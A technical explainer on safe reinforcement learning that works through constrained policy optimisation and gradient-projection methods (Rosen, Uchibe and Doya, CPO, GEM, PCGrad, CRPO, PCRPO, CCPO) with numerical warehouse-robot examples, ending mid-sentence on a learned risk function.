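# Policy updates constrained to protect a safety objective

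## Policies, rewards, costs and gradient steps

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine tries actions and receives a numerical reward for each, and an algorithm adjusts its behaviour in many small steps to increase the total reward. Some of those steps also make the behaviour more dangerous. For example, suppose a delivery robot is rewarded for crossing a warehouse quickly, and the fastest route runs close to the people at the packing tables. Once the robot starts to learn that route, each training step that makes it faster also brings it nearer to them.

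Researchers in safe reinforcement learning have developed several ways to restrict the training step. Some methods remove the harmful part of the step. Others accept only steps that improve both task performance and safety, and others search for the best step that keeps expected harm under a limit. The usual motive is to prevent physical harm. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the example of a factory robot arm that learns to assemble a new product and may hurt the people working beside it. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*, write that free exploration may be acceptable when a simulator is available, but that without one it can harm the robot or the objects and people near it.

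### The robot's task as a decision problem

At each moment the robot is in some state z (its position and speed, and where the people are) and takes an action a. Its policy, written π_θ(a | z), is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy is usually a neural network, and θ stands for its parameters, the numbers that training changes. Running the policy from a starting state produces a trajectory:

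τ = (z_0, a_0, z_1, a_1, …)

Each step of the trajectory earns a reward R. The return of the policy is the expected total,

J(π) = E[R_0 + γR_1 + γ²R_2 + …],

where E is the average over trajectories and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one.

Safety enters as a second signal of the same form. A designer attaches a cost C to each step, say 1 whenever the robot is within a metre of a person and 0 otherwise, and the expected cost of the policy is

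J_C(π) = E[C_0 + γC_1 + γ²C_2 + …].

The safety objective is then −J_C, which rises as cost falls. Putting the two signals together gives a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the standard formulation of the field:

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

The designer chooses the limit d, and the slack is the gap between the current cost and d. A problem may have several costs, each with its own limit. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) say this formulation is popular because cost has the same mathematical structure as return, so much of the existing theory carries over.

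One could instead subtract a weighted cost from the reward and train as usual, but the right weight is harder to choose in advance than a limit on cost. Achiam and colleagues tried this method on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred cost for leaving a safe zone. The robot incurred very high costs with a weight of 1, and never learned to collect any reward with a weight of 5.

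### From advantages to gradients

To improve a policy, an algorithm needs to know which actions are better than the policy's usual choice. Let V(z) be the expected discounted reward from state z onward, and Q(z, a) the same quantity when the first action is a. The advantage is the difference:

A(z, a) = Q(z, a) − V(z)

Suppose the robot reaches a corner where it can cut close to a worker or go wide, and its policy picks each with probability one half. Cutting close leads to a return of 10 and going wide to a return of 6. The average is 8, so the advantages are +2 and −2. If the expected costs are 3 and 1, the cost advantages are +1 and −1, so cutting close is better for the task but worse for safety.

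The policy gradient turns advantages into a direction for the parameters. In the form that Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use, the task gradient is

g = 1/(1 − γ) · E[A(z, a) ∇_θ log π_θ(a | z)],

where the average runs over the states the policy visits, with later visits discounted, and the actions it takes there. The term ∇_θ log π_θ(a | z) is the direction in which the parameters must move to make action a more likely. Multiplying it by the advantage makes good actions more likely and bad ones less so. The same formula with the cost advantage in place of A gives the cost gradient b, and the safety gradient is its opposite, s = −b.

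In the corner example, a single parameter θ sets the probability p of cutting close, using the logistic function p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The choice happens once, so the factor 1/(1 − γ) drops out. At p = 0.5, the task gradient is 1 and the cost gradient is 0.5. Both are positive and θ is the only parameter, so any small step that raises return also raises cost.

### What a small step predicts

For a small change x in a network's parameters, the task objective changes by about g·x and the safety objective by about s·x. Here g and s are the gradients of the two objectives, and the dot is the inner product (multiply the vectors entry by entry and add). Every method of restricting the step relies on this first-order prediction in some form.

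For example, a policy might have two parameters, with g = (2, 1) and s = (−1, 1). The first could be the robot's readiness to cut past people, and the second how early it plans its path through a busy area. Raising the first helps the task but harms safety, while raising the second helps both. The inner product g·s is −2 + 1 = −1. A negative value means gradient conflict, where a small step along either gradient harms the other objective. The table shows the predictions for three steps.

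| Step x | Predicted task change, g·x | Predicted safety change, s·x |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.1), along g | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| (−0.1, 0.1), along s | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| (0, 0.1), second parameter only | +0.1 | +0.1 |

When the task gradient g conflicts with the safety gradient s, the steepest step for improving the task harms safety, but other steps can improve the task without harming safety. Projection methods, for example, remove the component of g that opposes s and keep the rest.

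The prediction is accurate only for small steps. In the corner example, when θ moves from 0 to 0.1, the predicted rise in return is 0.1 and the true rise is 0.0999. When θ moves from 0 to 2, the predicted rise is 2 and the true rise is 1.52. Fan and colleagues state the general rule that the error shrinks faster than the step does. The algorithm cannot determine from g or s when a step is too long.

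### Measuring how far a policy has moved

In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) describe an algorithm that collects experience with the current policy and uses it to estimate the return of a new one. This estimate, called a surrogate, assumes that the new policy visits the same states as the old one. It matches the true return in value and slope at the current parameters, but a new policy that acts differently soon visits different states, so the assumption fails. The algorithm therefore needs a measure of how differently two policies act.

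The length of x is a poor measure, because the same change in parameters can matter a great deal in one place and hardly at all in another. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares probabilities directly. For old action probabilities p and new ones q it is

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log[p(a)/q(a)],

with the sum over actions. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Schulman and colleagues average it over the states that the present policy visits, since a separate limit for every state would mean too many constraints to handle.

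For small steps there is a convenient approximation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains it briefly: the divergence has its minimum, zero, at x = 0, so the constant and linear terms of its expansion vanish and the quadratic term remains,

D_KL ≈ ½ xᵀHx.

H is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the action probabilities are to each combination of parameters. In the corner example, H is just the number p(1 − p). At p = 0.5, H is 0.25, and raising θ by 1 produces a divergence of 0.120 (the approximation gives 0.125). At p = 0.99, the same change in θ produces a divergence of 0.0037 (the approximation gives 0.0050). This is about 33 times less because the robot was already almost certain to cut close and still is.

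*Natural Policy Gradients In Reinforcement Learning Explained* (2022) notes that when H is the identity matrix, the distance between policies reduces to the ordinary straight-line distance between their parameters. This is the simplest setting for the example with g = (2, 1) and s = (−1, 1), and it gives the step (0.2, 0.1) a divergence of about ½(0.04 + 0.01) = 0.025. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, chooses the step with the largest g·x among the steps that keep the predicted cost within the limit and ½ xᵀHx below a fixed bound.

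### Three requirements that share the name "safety"

Papers on safe reinforcement learning use "safe" for three quite different requirements. The non-worsening requirement is that no update may lower the safety objective, whatever its present level. The limit requirement is the CMDP constraint, J_C ≤ d, which allows cost to rise as long as it stays within the limit d. The every-state requirement is that the machine must never enter an unsafe state. In the example below, which uses invented figures, the robot's cost is the undiscounted number of time steps per trip that it spends within a metre of a person, and the limit is 5.

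| Update to the policy | Non-worsening | Limit of 5 | Every state safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost falls from 12 to 9 | met | failed | failed |
| Expected cost rises from 0 to 4 | failed | met | failed |
| Expected cost stays at 4: nine trips in ten are clean, the tenth has 40 close steps | met | met | failed |
| Cost stays at 0 on every trip | met | met | met |

Requiring cost to stay within a limit differs in practice from requiring it not to get worse, because a policy can often gain return by letting its cost rise to the limit. Fan and colleagues prove that in a finite CMDP, if no policy with the highest possible return satisfies the limit d, then every best permitted policy has a cost of exactly d. If a best permitted policy had a cost below d, one could mix in a little of a policy with higher return and higher cost. Return and cost are both linear in how often each state and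 action occurs, so the mixture would have a higher return and still satisfy the limit, which contradicts the assumption that the original policy was the best permitted one. A designer who sets d = 5 should therefore expect a well-trained robot's cost to come close to 5, even if it started at 0.

An average hides the case in the third row of the table. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its constraint on expected accumulated cost does not guarantee that every trajectory stays under the limit, and *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) makes the same distinction between expected performance and individual runs. Wachi and colleagues use an inequality that links the two: the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. An expected count of 0.05 thus means that at most one trip in twenty contains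 an unsafe step, but an expected count of 5 gives no information, because no probability exceeds 1. Discounting weakens the link further, because with γ = 0.99 a collision at step 300 adds only about 0.05 to the expected cost.

The right requirement depends on what the cost represents. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, accept a positive limit for things like battery use or wear, where a little more is tolerable. They reject it for collisions with people, arguing that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable, and point out that a common benchmark uses a limit of 25. They set d = 0 instead. If costs are never negative, an expected cost of zero means that unsafe states have probability zero, so the limit and every-state requirements coincide. Setting the limit to zero seems right in principle, but it is hard to verify by testing that a policy meets it. A robot that touches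 someone on 3 per cent of its trips has about a one in twenty chance of completing 100 test trips without contact.

A requirement that every state be safe must specify whether "safe" refers only to the present or also to what follows. A robot travelling at 2 metres per second that can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop. If a person is standing in its path 1.5 metres away, the robot has not hit them yet, but braking can no longer prevent it. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) distinguishes the states that violate no constraint now from the smaller set of states from which the policy will continue to violate none. It criticises expected cost for not showing directly whether an action is moving the system out of that smaller set.

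Methods also differ in when a requirement has to hold. In *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) sort methods by whether they aim for safety throughout training or only after the policy has converged. Achiam and colleagues aim for every policy during training to at least nearly satisfy the limit. Wagner and colleagues focus on the final policy and assume that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting. A robot that learns on a working warehouse floor needs a method that aims for safety throughout training.

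### What the measured objective leaves out

All of these methods protect a safety cost that someone has to define. The warehouse robot's cost counts close passes but not blocked fire exits or boxes left where someone will trip over them, so an update can satisfy every condition on s·x while making both of these hazards more common. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of systems that plan with learned models of their surroundings, lists such specification errors separately from prediction errors. A collision may occur because the safety cost was wrong, even though the model predicted events adequately.

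Sometimes the system must learn the cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) treats the case where the algorithm has to infer both the cost function and the limit. Learned costs can contain errors that no restriction on the step will repair. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with two actions and a cost limit of zero. The safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the unsafe action has reward 1 and cost 1. The unsafe event was missing from the data, so the learned cost is 0 for both. The algorithm observes the real cost and keeps raising the penalty weight indefinitely, but the policy stays unsafe because the weight multiplies a predicted cost that is the same for either action. The learned cost advantage is zero everywhere, so s is the zero vector, s·x = 0 for every possible step x, and a test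 for harm to safety would pass every step.

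## Removing the part of a task gradient that harms safety

The simplest way to restrict a step is to change the task gradient g as little as possible, just enough that the predicted safety change is no longer negative. Written as an optimisation problem, this is

minimise ½|x − g|² subject to s·x ≥ 0.

Here x is the update direction, which the algorithm multiplies by a small step size before changing the parameters. The condition s·x ≥ 0 requires that, to first order, the update not worsen the safety objective. The vectors that satisfy it fill half of the parameter space, bounded by the vectors perpendicular to the safety gradient s.

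### Finding the closest permitted direction

If g·s ≥ 0, the task gradient already satisfies the condition. Nothing can be closer to g than g itself, so x = g.

If g·s < 0, the task gradient lies on the wrong side of the boundary. The closest permitted vector must then lie exactly on the boundary, because from any point further inside one could move straight towards g and get closer without breaking the condition. The shortest route from g to the boundary runs parallel to s, so x = g + λs for some number λ. Setting s·x = 0 gives g·s + λ|s|² = 0, hence λ = −g·s/|s|², and

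x = g − (g·s/|s|²)s.

This is one-sided projection. It changes g and leaves s alone, whereas two-sided projection also removes from s the component that opposes g.

With g = (2, 1) and s = (−1, 1), the inner product g·s is −1 and |s|² is 2, so λ = 0.5 and

x = (2, 1) + 0.5(−1, 1) = (1.5, 1.5).

The predicted safety change s·x is −1.5 + 1.5 = 0. The predicted task gain per unit of step size falls from g·g = 5 to g·x = 4.5. The projected step still makes the warehouse robot more ready to cut past people, but by less than g would, and it offsets that increase by having the robot plan its path earlier.

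A step along the projected direction x never harms the task to first order. Since x is perpendicular to s and differs from g only by a multiple of s, g·x equals |x|², which cannot be negative. It is zero only when g points opposite to s, and then the algorithm takes no step.

λ works like a penalty weight, because g + 0.5s is the gradient of return minus half the expected cost. Projection recalculates this weight at every step, so λ would rise to 1 if the task gradient changed to (3, 1). The scale of the cost doesn't affect x. Assigning a cost of 100 instead of 1 to each close pass makes s a hundred times longer, but the formula uses only the direction of s. The real cost can still rise because of curvature or errors in the estimate of s, so the step is not certain to be safe.

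### Several safety objectives at once

A robot may have several costs, with safety gradients s₁, …, s_m. The closest direction that harms none of them solves

minimise ½|x − g|² subject to s_i·x ≥ 0 for every i.

This is a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Its solution has the form

x = g + λ₁s₁ + … + λ_m s_m,

where no λ_i is negative, and λ_i is positive only if s_i·x = 0. A constraint that x satisfies with room to spare therefore has no effect on the answer.

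The program looks expensive, because x has as many entries as the network has parameters. However, the only real unknowns are the m weights. They solve a smaller problem, the dual:

minimise ½|λ₁s₁ + … + λ_m s_m|² + λ₁(g·s₁) + … + λ_m(g·s_m) subject to every λ_i ≥ 0.

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) uses this dual to train an image classifier with about 1.1 million parameters on 20 tasks in sequence. The dual has at most 19 unknowns, one for each earlier task, so solving it takes little computation. Most of the extra computation goes into calculating a separate gradient for each constraint.

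Applying the one-constraint formula to each safety gradient in turn, instead of solving the program, can fail because a later correction may undo an earlier one. Suppose the robot has a third parameter, its speed in empty aisles, which affects only the task, so the task gradient is g = (2, 1, 1). The gradient for keeping away from people is s₁ = (−1, 1, 0). Early planning also takes the robot through the forklift lane more often, so the gradient for avoiding forklifts is s₂ = (0, −1, 0).

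| Method | Direction x | Task, g·x | People, s₁·x | Forklifts, s₂·x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | (2, 1, 1) | 6 | −1 | −1 |
| Correct for people, then forklifts | (1.5, 0, 1) | 4 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Correct for forklifts, then people | (1, 1, 1) | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| Quadratic program | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Correcting for people makes the robot plan earlier, and correcting for forklifts then removes the early planning. The result is worse for people than the original gradient. In general, the second correction adds a positive multiple of s₂, which changes the prediction for people by that multiple of s₁·s₂. This harms people only when s₁ and s₂ conflict, as they do here (s₁·s₂ = −1). A single pass is therefore not guaranteed to remove the harm to people. Repeating the pair of corrections halves the remaining harm each time and approaches (0, 0, 1), so an algorithm could also cycle through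 the constraints many times.

The only kind of step that helps the task without harming either safety objective is to drive faster in empty aisles, and the quadratic program finds it. The predicted gain is a sixth of the original.

### Rosen's method and its first use in reinforcement learning

Rosen (1960) introduced gradient projection in *The Gradient Projection Method for Nonlinear Programming. Part I. Linear Constraints*, as a way to maximise or minimise a function within a region that has flat sides. Inside the region, the method follows the gradient. At a side, it removes the component of the gradient that points out of the region and moves along the side. Because the side is flat, a step of any length along it does not break that constraint. A limit on a policy's expected cost usually has a curved boundary in parameter space, so the same move keeps the cost only approximately constant.

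Proving that the method converges took nearly thirty years. *Discussion on the convergence of Rosen's gradient projection method* (1987) called a rigorous proof an open question and gave one for three dimensions. *Global convergence of Rosen's gradient projection method* (1989) claimed to resolve the problem completely.

Eiji Uchibe and Kenji Doya of the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology brought the method to policy gradients in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning from Intrinsic and Extrinsic Rewards*, a 2007 conference paper that also appeared as a book chapter in 2009. They wanted a robot to learn from an "intrinsic" reward, which it computes from its own sensors and which encourages exploration, within bounds set by "extrinsic" rewards from the experimenter. Safety was not their main concern. The robot maximises the long-term average of the intrinsic reward and must keep the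 average of each extrinsic reward i at or above a threshold G_i. This is a limit requirement with the sign reversed, since a floor on a reward is the same as a ceiling on a cost.

Each round of their algorithm has four steps:

1. The robot runs its present policy for an episode.
2. For each reward, a separate estimator (a "critic") calculates the long-term average and its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters.
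3. The algorithm compares the averages with their thresholds and lists the active constraints, those whose boundary the policy has reached or crossed. A policy that is strictly inside every boundary has no active constraints.
4. If the list is empty, the algorithm takes an ordinary gradient step. Otherwise it projects the task gradient against all the active constraints together and adds a restoration move d, which pushes violated constraints back towards their thresholds.

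In the standard form of gradient projection, with the active constraints' gradients as the columns of a matrix N, the projection multiplies g by

P = I − N(NᵀN)⁻¹Nᵀ,

and the restoration move is N(NᵀN)⁻¹ times the list of shortfalls. With s = (−1, 1) as the only active gradient and a shortfall of 1, Pg is (1.5, 1.5) and d is (−0.5, 0.5). Uchibe and Doya set the learning rates for both parts to 0.02, which gives a parameter change of (0.02, 0.04). The predicted task gain is 0.08 and the predicted safety gain is 0.02, or 2 per cent of the shortfall. If the gradients stayed the same, the policy would need about 35 updates to halve its violation.

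Unlike one-sided projection, the matrix P removes the component of g along an active gradient whatever its sign. If g were (1, 2), following it would help both the task and safety, and one-sided projection would leave it unchanged. P turns it into (1.5, 1.5) and discards the safety gain. If g points the same way as s, Pg is zero and the algorithm would stop, even though following g would improve both objectives. To handle this case, Uchibe and Doya inspect the Lagrange multipliers, which play the role of the weights λ_i. When Pg is zero and the multipliers show that the policy could still improve, the algorithm deletes one constraint from the active list and projects again. Uchibe and Doya use a pseudo-inverse when NᵀN has no inverse, which can happen because errors in sampled data may make the gradients of different constraints nearly or exactly dependent.

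### What the robots learned

Uchibe and Doya first tested the algorithm on a problem with three states and three actions, where each action had its intended effect 80 per cent of the time. The problem had one reward to maximise and three constraints with thresholds of zero. The experiment consisted of 20 runs and compared the algorithm with two simpler methods. One followed a constraint's gradient whenever that constraint was violated and the task gradient otherwise, and the other maximised the sum of all four rewards.

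Projection satisfied the constraints early, with very little variation between runs after about 1,000 episodes, and found the best permitted policy. The switching method satisfied the constraints more slowly and failed to maximise the task reward. Its estimates of the averages were noisy, so some constraint often appeared violated and the algorithm rarely used the task gradient. Maximising the sum gave the highest task reward but broke one of the constraints. In one state, the method learned an action with rewards of 2, 1, −1 and 0 because they total 2, despite the −1.

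The second test used a simulated robot arm with two joints and four fixed objects within reach. The intrinsic reward depended on the distance from the tip of the arm to the nearest object, so the arm learned to touch things. One extrinsic reward kept the joint angles within bounds. The other was positive for touching a square, negative for touching a star, and zero for a circle or a triangle. Each of the 20 runs lasted 10,000 episodes of up to 1,000 time steps.

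With both thresholds at zero, the arm touched the star early in training and learned to avoid it after about 1,000 episodes. In one typical run, it started next to the star and reached for the triangle. When the experimenters raised the threshold on the second reward to 0.5, avoiding the star was no longer enough. The arm touched the square more and more often, and its contact with the other objects gradually fell to zero. A small change in one threshold changed the whole task. Uchibe and Doya list automatic tuning of the thresholds as future work. The simulation ignored the arm's dynamics, so it gives no evidence about momentum or braking.

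Uchibe and Doya (2008) also used the method on physical robots in *Finding intrinsic rewards by embodied evolution and constrained reinforcement learning*. They placed three Cyber Rodents, wheeled robots 22 centimetres long, in a walled field of 6 by 5 metres with battery packs and four obstacles. The extrinsic rewards covered avoiding collisions, capturing batteries and exchanging "genes" by infrared, while an evolutionary process searched for useful intrinsic rewards. All three robots learned to forage after about 130 minutes. Avoidance took longer to learn than in Uchibe and Doya's earlier studies, and they attribute the delay to the slowness of the policy gradient. The experiment shows the method working on hardware, but the evolving rewards make it hard to isolate the contribution of projection.

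### Could the method keep a safe policy safe?

In their paper on CPO, Achiam and colleagues called Uchibe and Doya's algorithm heuristic. They objected mainly that it could not prevent a policy from becoming unsafe.

Applying the correction only to active constraints can let a step cross the safety limit. Suppose the robot's expected cost is 4.9 and the limit is 5. No constraint is active, so the algorithm takes an ordinary step. With a step size of 0.2, the parameters change by (0.4, 0.2), the predicted cost rises by 0.2, and the policy ends up at 5.1. The algorithm could have predicted this from the cost gradient, but it doesn't use that gradient until the policy reaches the boundary. It then projects the task gradient and brings the cost back down at the slow rate calculated above.

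The flaw is in when the projection is applied, and a small change to the condition fixes it. With b = −s = (1, −1) as the cost gradient and a slack of 0.1, the parameter change closest to (0.4, 0.2) that satisfies b·x ≤ 0.1 is (0.35, 0.25), which brings the predicted cost to exactly 5. Projecting at every step, whatever the slack, also avoids the problem, but it gives up the extra return that would be possible if the cost only had to stay within a limit.

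A more recent fix by Fan and colleagues always removes the component of g along b, so the projected part of the step leaves predicted cost unchanged. It then adds a separate move along b, proportional to the gap between the current cost and the limit. This move raises the cost when the policy is below the limit and lowers it when the policy is above. At a cost of 4.9, with a step size of 0.2 and a weight of 1 on the extra move, the predicted rise is only about 0.03. The rise shrinks as the cost nears the limit. Fan and colleagues prove that the cost converges to the limit from either side, assuming exact gradients and some regularity conditions. A robot learning from samples will not meet these assumptions exactly.

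CPO includes the predicted cost in its condition from the start, so it would reject the step from 4.9 to 5.1. Its guarantee is weaker than the objection might suggest, however. Achiam and colleagues prove that after an update that solves their constrained problem, the true cost is at most

d + √(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)²,

where δ is the bound on the average KL divergence and ε is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, in absolute value. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the added term is 140. If each time step costs either 0 or 1, the discounted cost can never exceed 100, so in this case the bound rules nothing out. It does show that the possible violation shrinks with the trust region, and the chapter by Uchibe and Doya contains no comparable result.

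The simulated arm started with an untrained policy and had to touch the star before it received any negative reward for doing so. Until then, the data contained nothing from which to estimate that part of the safety gradient. CPO also estimates its costs from experience, so checking the predicted cost earlier would not have prevented that first touch.

### Projection in continual and multi-task learning

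The same geometry appears in research on forgetting. A network that learns tasks one after another tends to lose its ability on earlier ones, because each new gradient step overwrites what the network learned before. Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, stores a small set of examples from each past task and calculates a gradient on each set. It then uses the quadratic program to project the new task's gradient so that no past task's loss on its stored examples should rise. The past tasks correspond to safety objectives, since GEM leaves their gradients unchanged and alters only the new task's gradient.

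In one experiment, the network learned 20 tasks, each using handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. After one pass through the data, GEM averaged 86 per cent accuracy, against 53 per cent for the same network without protection. With GEM, accuracy on earlier tasks rose by an average of 5 percentage points after the network learned later ones, while without protection it fell by 8. With five passes per task, it fell by 2 points with GEM and 40 without, so the constraints greatly reduced forgetting but did not eliminate it.

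GEM's accuracy also depended on how much data it stored. On a set of photographs in 100 categories, it rose from 49 per cent with 200 stored examples to 65 per cent with 5,120. The constraint applies only to the loss on the stored examples, and a few examples represent a task poorly. A safety gradient estimated from a few trips would have the same weakness.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato found it useful to add a small constant to the weights λ_i after solving the program, which favours steps that improve past tasks. With one safety gradient, this adds a safety margin. In the example with g = (2, 1), raising λ from 0.5 to 0.6 gives x = (1.4, 1.6), which increases the predicted safety gain from 0 to 0.2 and reduces the task gain from 4.5 to 4.4.

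Some continual-learning methods save computation by projecting only against the average gradient of the past tasks. This is risky for safety. In the example with people and forklifts, the average of s₁ and s₂ is (−0.5, 0, 0), and projecting g = (2, 1, 1) against it gives (0, 1, 1). The average safety change is zero, but the robot becomes safer around people and more dangerous around forklifts.

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies projection to tasks that a network learns at the same time. Its method, PCGrad, compares each task's gradient with the others in random order, removes the opposing component wherever two gradients conflict, and then combines the altered gradients. On a benchmark of 10 simulated robot-arm manipulation tasks, PCGrad learned all 10, while ordinary joint training with the same learning algorithm learned fewer than half.

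PCGrad gives every task some protection from the others but prioritises none, so if one of the tasks is safety, it will alter the safety gradient as readily as any other. It also makes its corrections one after another, so with three or more objectives a later correction can undo an earlier one. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which proposes a rival method, points out that PCGrad has no clear optimisation objective at each step and that the random order of the corrections is important to its performance in practice.

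The purpose is also different. Yu and colleagues argue that conflict between gradients is harmful when one gradient is much larger than another and the objectives curve sharply, because the update then helps the dominant task less, and harms the other more, than predicted. They don't consider conflict harmful in itself, since averaging the gradients is a correct way to improve average performance. In safe reinforcement learning, a conflict matters even when both gradients are the same size and the prediction is perfect, because a gain on the task does not make up for a collision.

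## Updates that must improve the task and safety together

One-sided projection cannot repair a policy that is already unsafe. While the gradients conflict, it holds the predicted cost constant, so a warehouse robot with an expected cost of 12 and a limit of 5 would stay at about 12. Lowering the cost requires steps that raise the safety objective. An algorithm can alternate these with ordinary task steps or look for single steps that improve both objectives.

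### Switching between task steps and cost steps

Xu, Liang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, chose to alternate. Their algorithm, constraint-rectified policy optimisation (CRPO), repeats this cycle:

1. Estimate the return and every expected cost of the current policy.
2. If each cost is at most its limit plus a small tolerance, save the policy and take one step that raises return, ignoring the costs.
3. Otherwise, pick any cost that is too high and take one step that lowers it, ignoring return.

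At the end, the algorithm returns one of the saved policies at random. It can use any standard policy-optimisation method for its steps, and the first policy does not have to satisfy the limits.

Xu and colleagues designed CRPO as an alternative to Lagrangian methods, which add a weighted cost to the objective and raise or lower the weight during training. They argue that this weight responds too slowly. Suppose it has climbed to 1 while the robot was over the limit, and the cost then drops to one unit below the limit. With a learning rate of 0.035, the weight falls by 0.035 per update and takes about 29 updates to reach zero. Until then the algorithm keeps giving up return for safety that the limit does not require, whereas CRPO goes back to task steps immediately.

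The theoretical bounds on the selected policy's shortfall in return and its excess cost both shrink in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of updates, so four times as many updates halve them. For the comparable Lagrangian method that Xu and colleagues cite, the bound on excess cost shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many updates. The 1/√T bounds apply to the policy that the algorithm selects at the end, and policies along the way can still exceed the limit.

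Switching has a weakness near the limit, where CRPO can alternate between task steps and cost steps, as Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In the running example, with g = (2, 1), s = (−1, 1) and a step size of 0.1, a task step raises return by 0.5 and cost by 0.1, and a cost step lowers cost by 0.2 and return by 0.1. If the limit is 5, the tolerance is zero and the cost starts at 4.95, the cost cycles through 4.95, 5.05 and 4.85, so one policy in three is over the limit.

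Each cycle contains two task steps and one cost step, which add up to 2g + s = (3, 3). This is the same direction as one-sided projection, (1.5, 1.5), so the oscillation reaches the same place by a longer route. The average predicted gain is 0.3 per update, against 0.45 for projection with the same step size. The loss grows as the two gradients conflict more. If the safety gradient were s = (−2, −0.5), which points almost directly against g, a task step would gain 0.5 and the next cost step would undo 0.45 of that.

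CRPO's rule is close to the switching rule that did badly in Uchibe and Doya's three-state test, where noisy estimates kept making some constraint look violated. The tolerance makes such false alarms less common but also lets the real cost exceed the limit by that amount.

### Mixing the gradients near the limit

Gu and colleagues replaced the abrupt switch with a gradual one. Their method, projection constraint-rectified policy optimisation (PCRPO), surrounds the cost limit d with a band from d + h⁻ to d + h⁺, where h⁻ ≤ 0 ≤ h⁺. The algorithm follows s alone above the band, g alone below it, and a mixture of the two inside it. The form of the mixture depends on whether the two gradients conflict.

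If g·s ≥ 0, the update is the plain average, ½(g + s). If g·s < 0, the algorithm first applies two-sided projection:

g⁺ = g − (g·s/|s|²)s and s⁺ = s − (g·s/|g|²)g.

It then averages the results. In the running example,

g⁺ = (1.5, 1.5), s⁺ = (−0.6, 1.2), and ½(g⁺ + s⁺) = (0.45, 1.35).

The predicted gains per unit of step size are 2.25 for the task and 0.9 for safety.

Suppose the robot's limit is 5 and the band runs from 4 to 6. At a cost of 7 the robot works only on safety, and at 5.5 it works on both safety and the task. It still works on both at 4.5, although it already satisfies the limit, so its cost should drift down towards 4. There the algorithm alternates between steps that work on both and steps that work only on the task. This does less damage than oscillating around the limit, because neither kind of step is predicted to lower return. Gu and colleagues also let the band shrink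 during training, which brings the final cost closer to the limit.

The two ends of the band can be set separately. With h⁻ = 0, the algorithm never mixes while the policy satisfies the limit, so it leaves no margin. With h⁺ = 0, it follows s alone as soon as the cost exceeds the limit, as CRPO does.

### Does a longer update mean a better one?

To justify the projections, Gu and colleagues compare ½(g⁺ + s⁺) with the plain average ½(g + s). They claim that when the gradients are at least 90 degrees apart, the projected average is at least as long as the plain one, and they take this as evidence that projection handles conflict better.

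The claim holds in the running example, where the lengths are 1.42 and 1.12. It also holds for any obtuse angle when g and s have the same length, but it fails in general. Suppose g has length 2, s has length 1 and the angle between them is ψ. Then

|½(g + s)|² = ¼(5 + 4 cos ψ) and |½(g⁺ + s⁺)|² = ¼ sin²ψ (5 − 4 cos ψ).

The plain average and the projected average are equally long at about 157 degrees. Beyond that, the projected average is shorter. At 170 degrees its length is 0.26, compared with 0.51 for the plain average.

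The projected sum can be shorter than the plain sum. Gu and colleagues infer that it must be longer, because projection adds a positive multiple of s to g and a positive multiple of g to s. However, g and s point in nearly opposite directions, so larger amounts of both can cancel more completely. At 170 degrees, the plain sum combines vectors of length 2 and 1 and has a length of about 1. The projected sum combines vectors of length 2.98 and 2.97 and has a length of about 0.5.

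Updates should be judged by the signs of g·x and s·x, the predicted changes in the task and safety objectives, rather than by their length. Two-sided projection does well on this test. When g and s are 170 degrees apart, the plain average is longer than the projected average, but its predicted safety change is −0.48. The projected average has predicted improvements of 0.06 for the task and 0.015 for safety.

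Gu and colleagues also contrast their update with ½(g + s⁺), which projects only the safety gradient. They attribute this update to PCGrad, the multi-task method of Yu and colleagues. As they say, it can still conflict with s, because it keeps the part of g that opposes s. But with two objectives, PCGrad projects both gradients, so when the gradients conflict, its update has the same direction as PCRPO's.

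The convergence theorem guarantees only that the sum of the two objectives rises at every step, which is weaker than what the geometry implies. The sum would also rise if return increased by 3 and cost increased by 2.

### A risk function for future violations

Cone-constrained policy optimisation (CCPO), by Hao and colleagues, combines two-sided projection with a different safety objective. It replaces expected cost with a learned "constraint aggregation function", written here as F, to capture violations that have not happened yet.

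The first ingredient is a number u(z) between 0 and 1 that measures how unsafe state z is now. It is zero if z violates no constraint, and it rises towards 1 as violations become larger. If there are several constraints, u combines them in a single number, and a setting determines how far the worst violation dominates. F then adds up the unsafety along the robot's future path:

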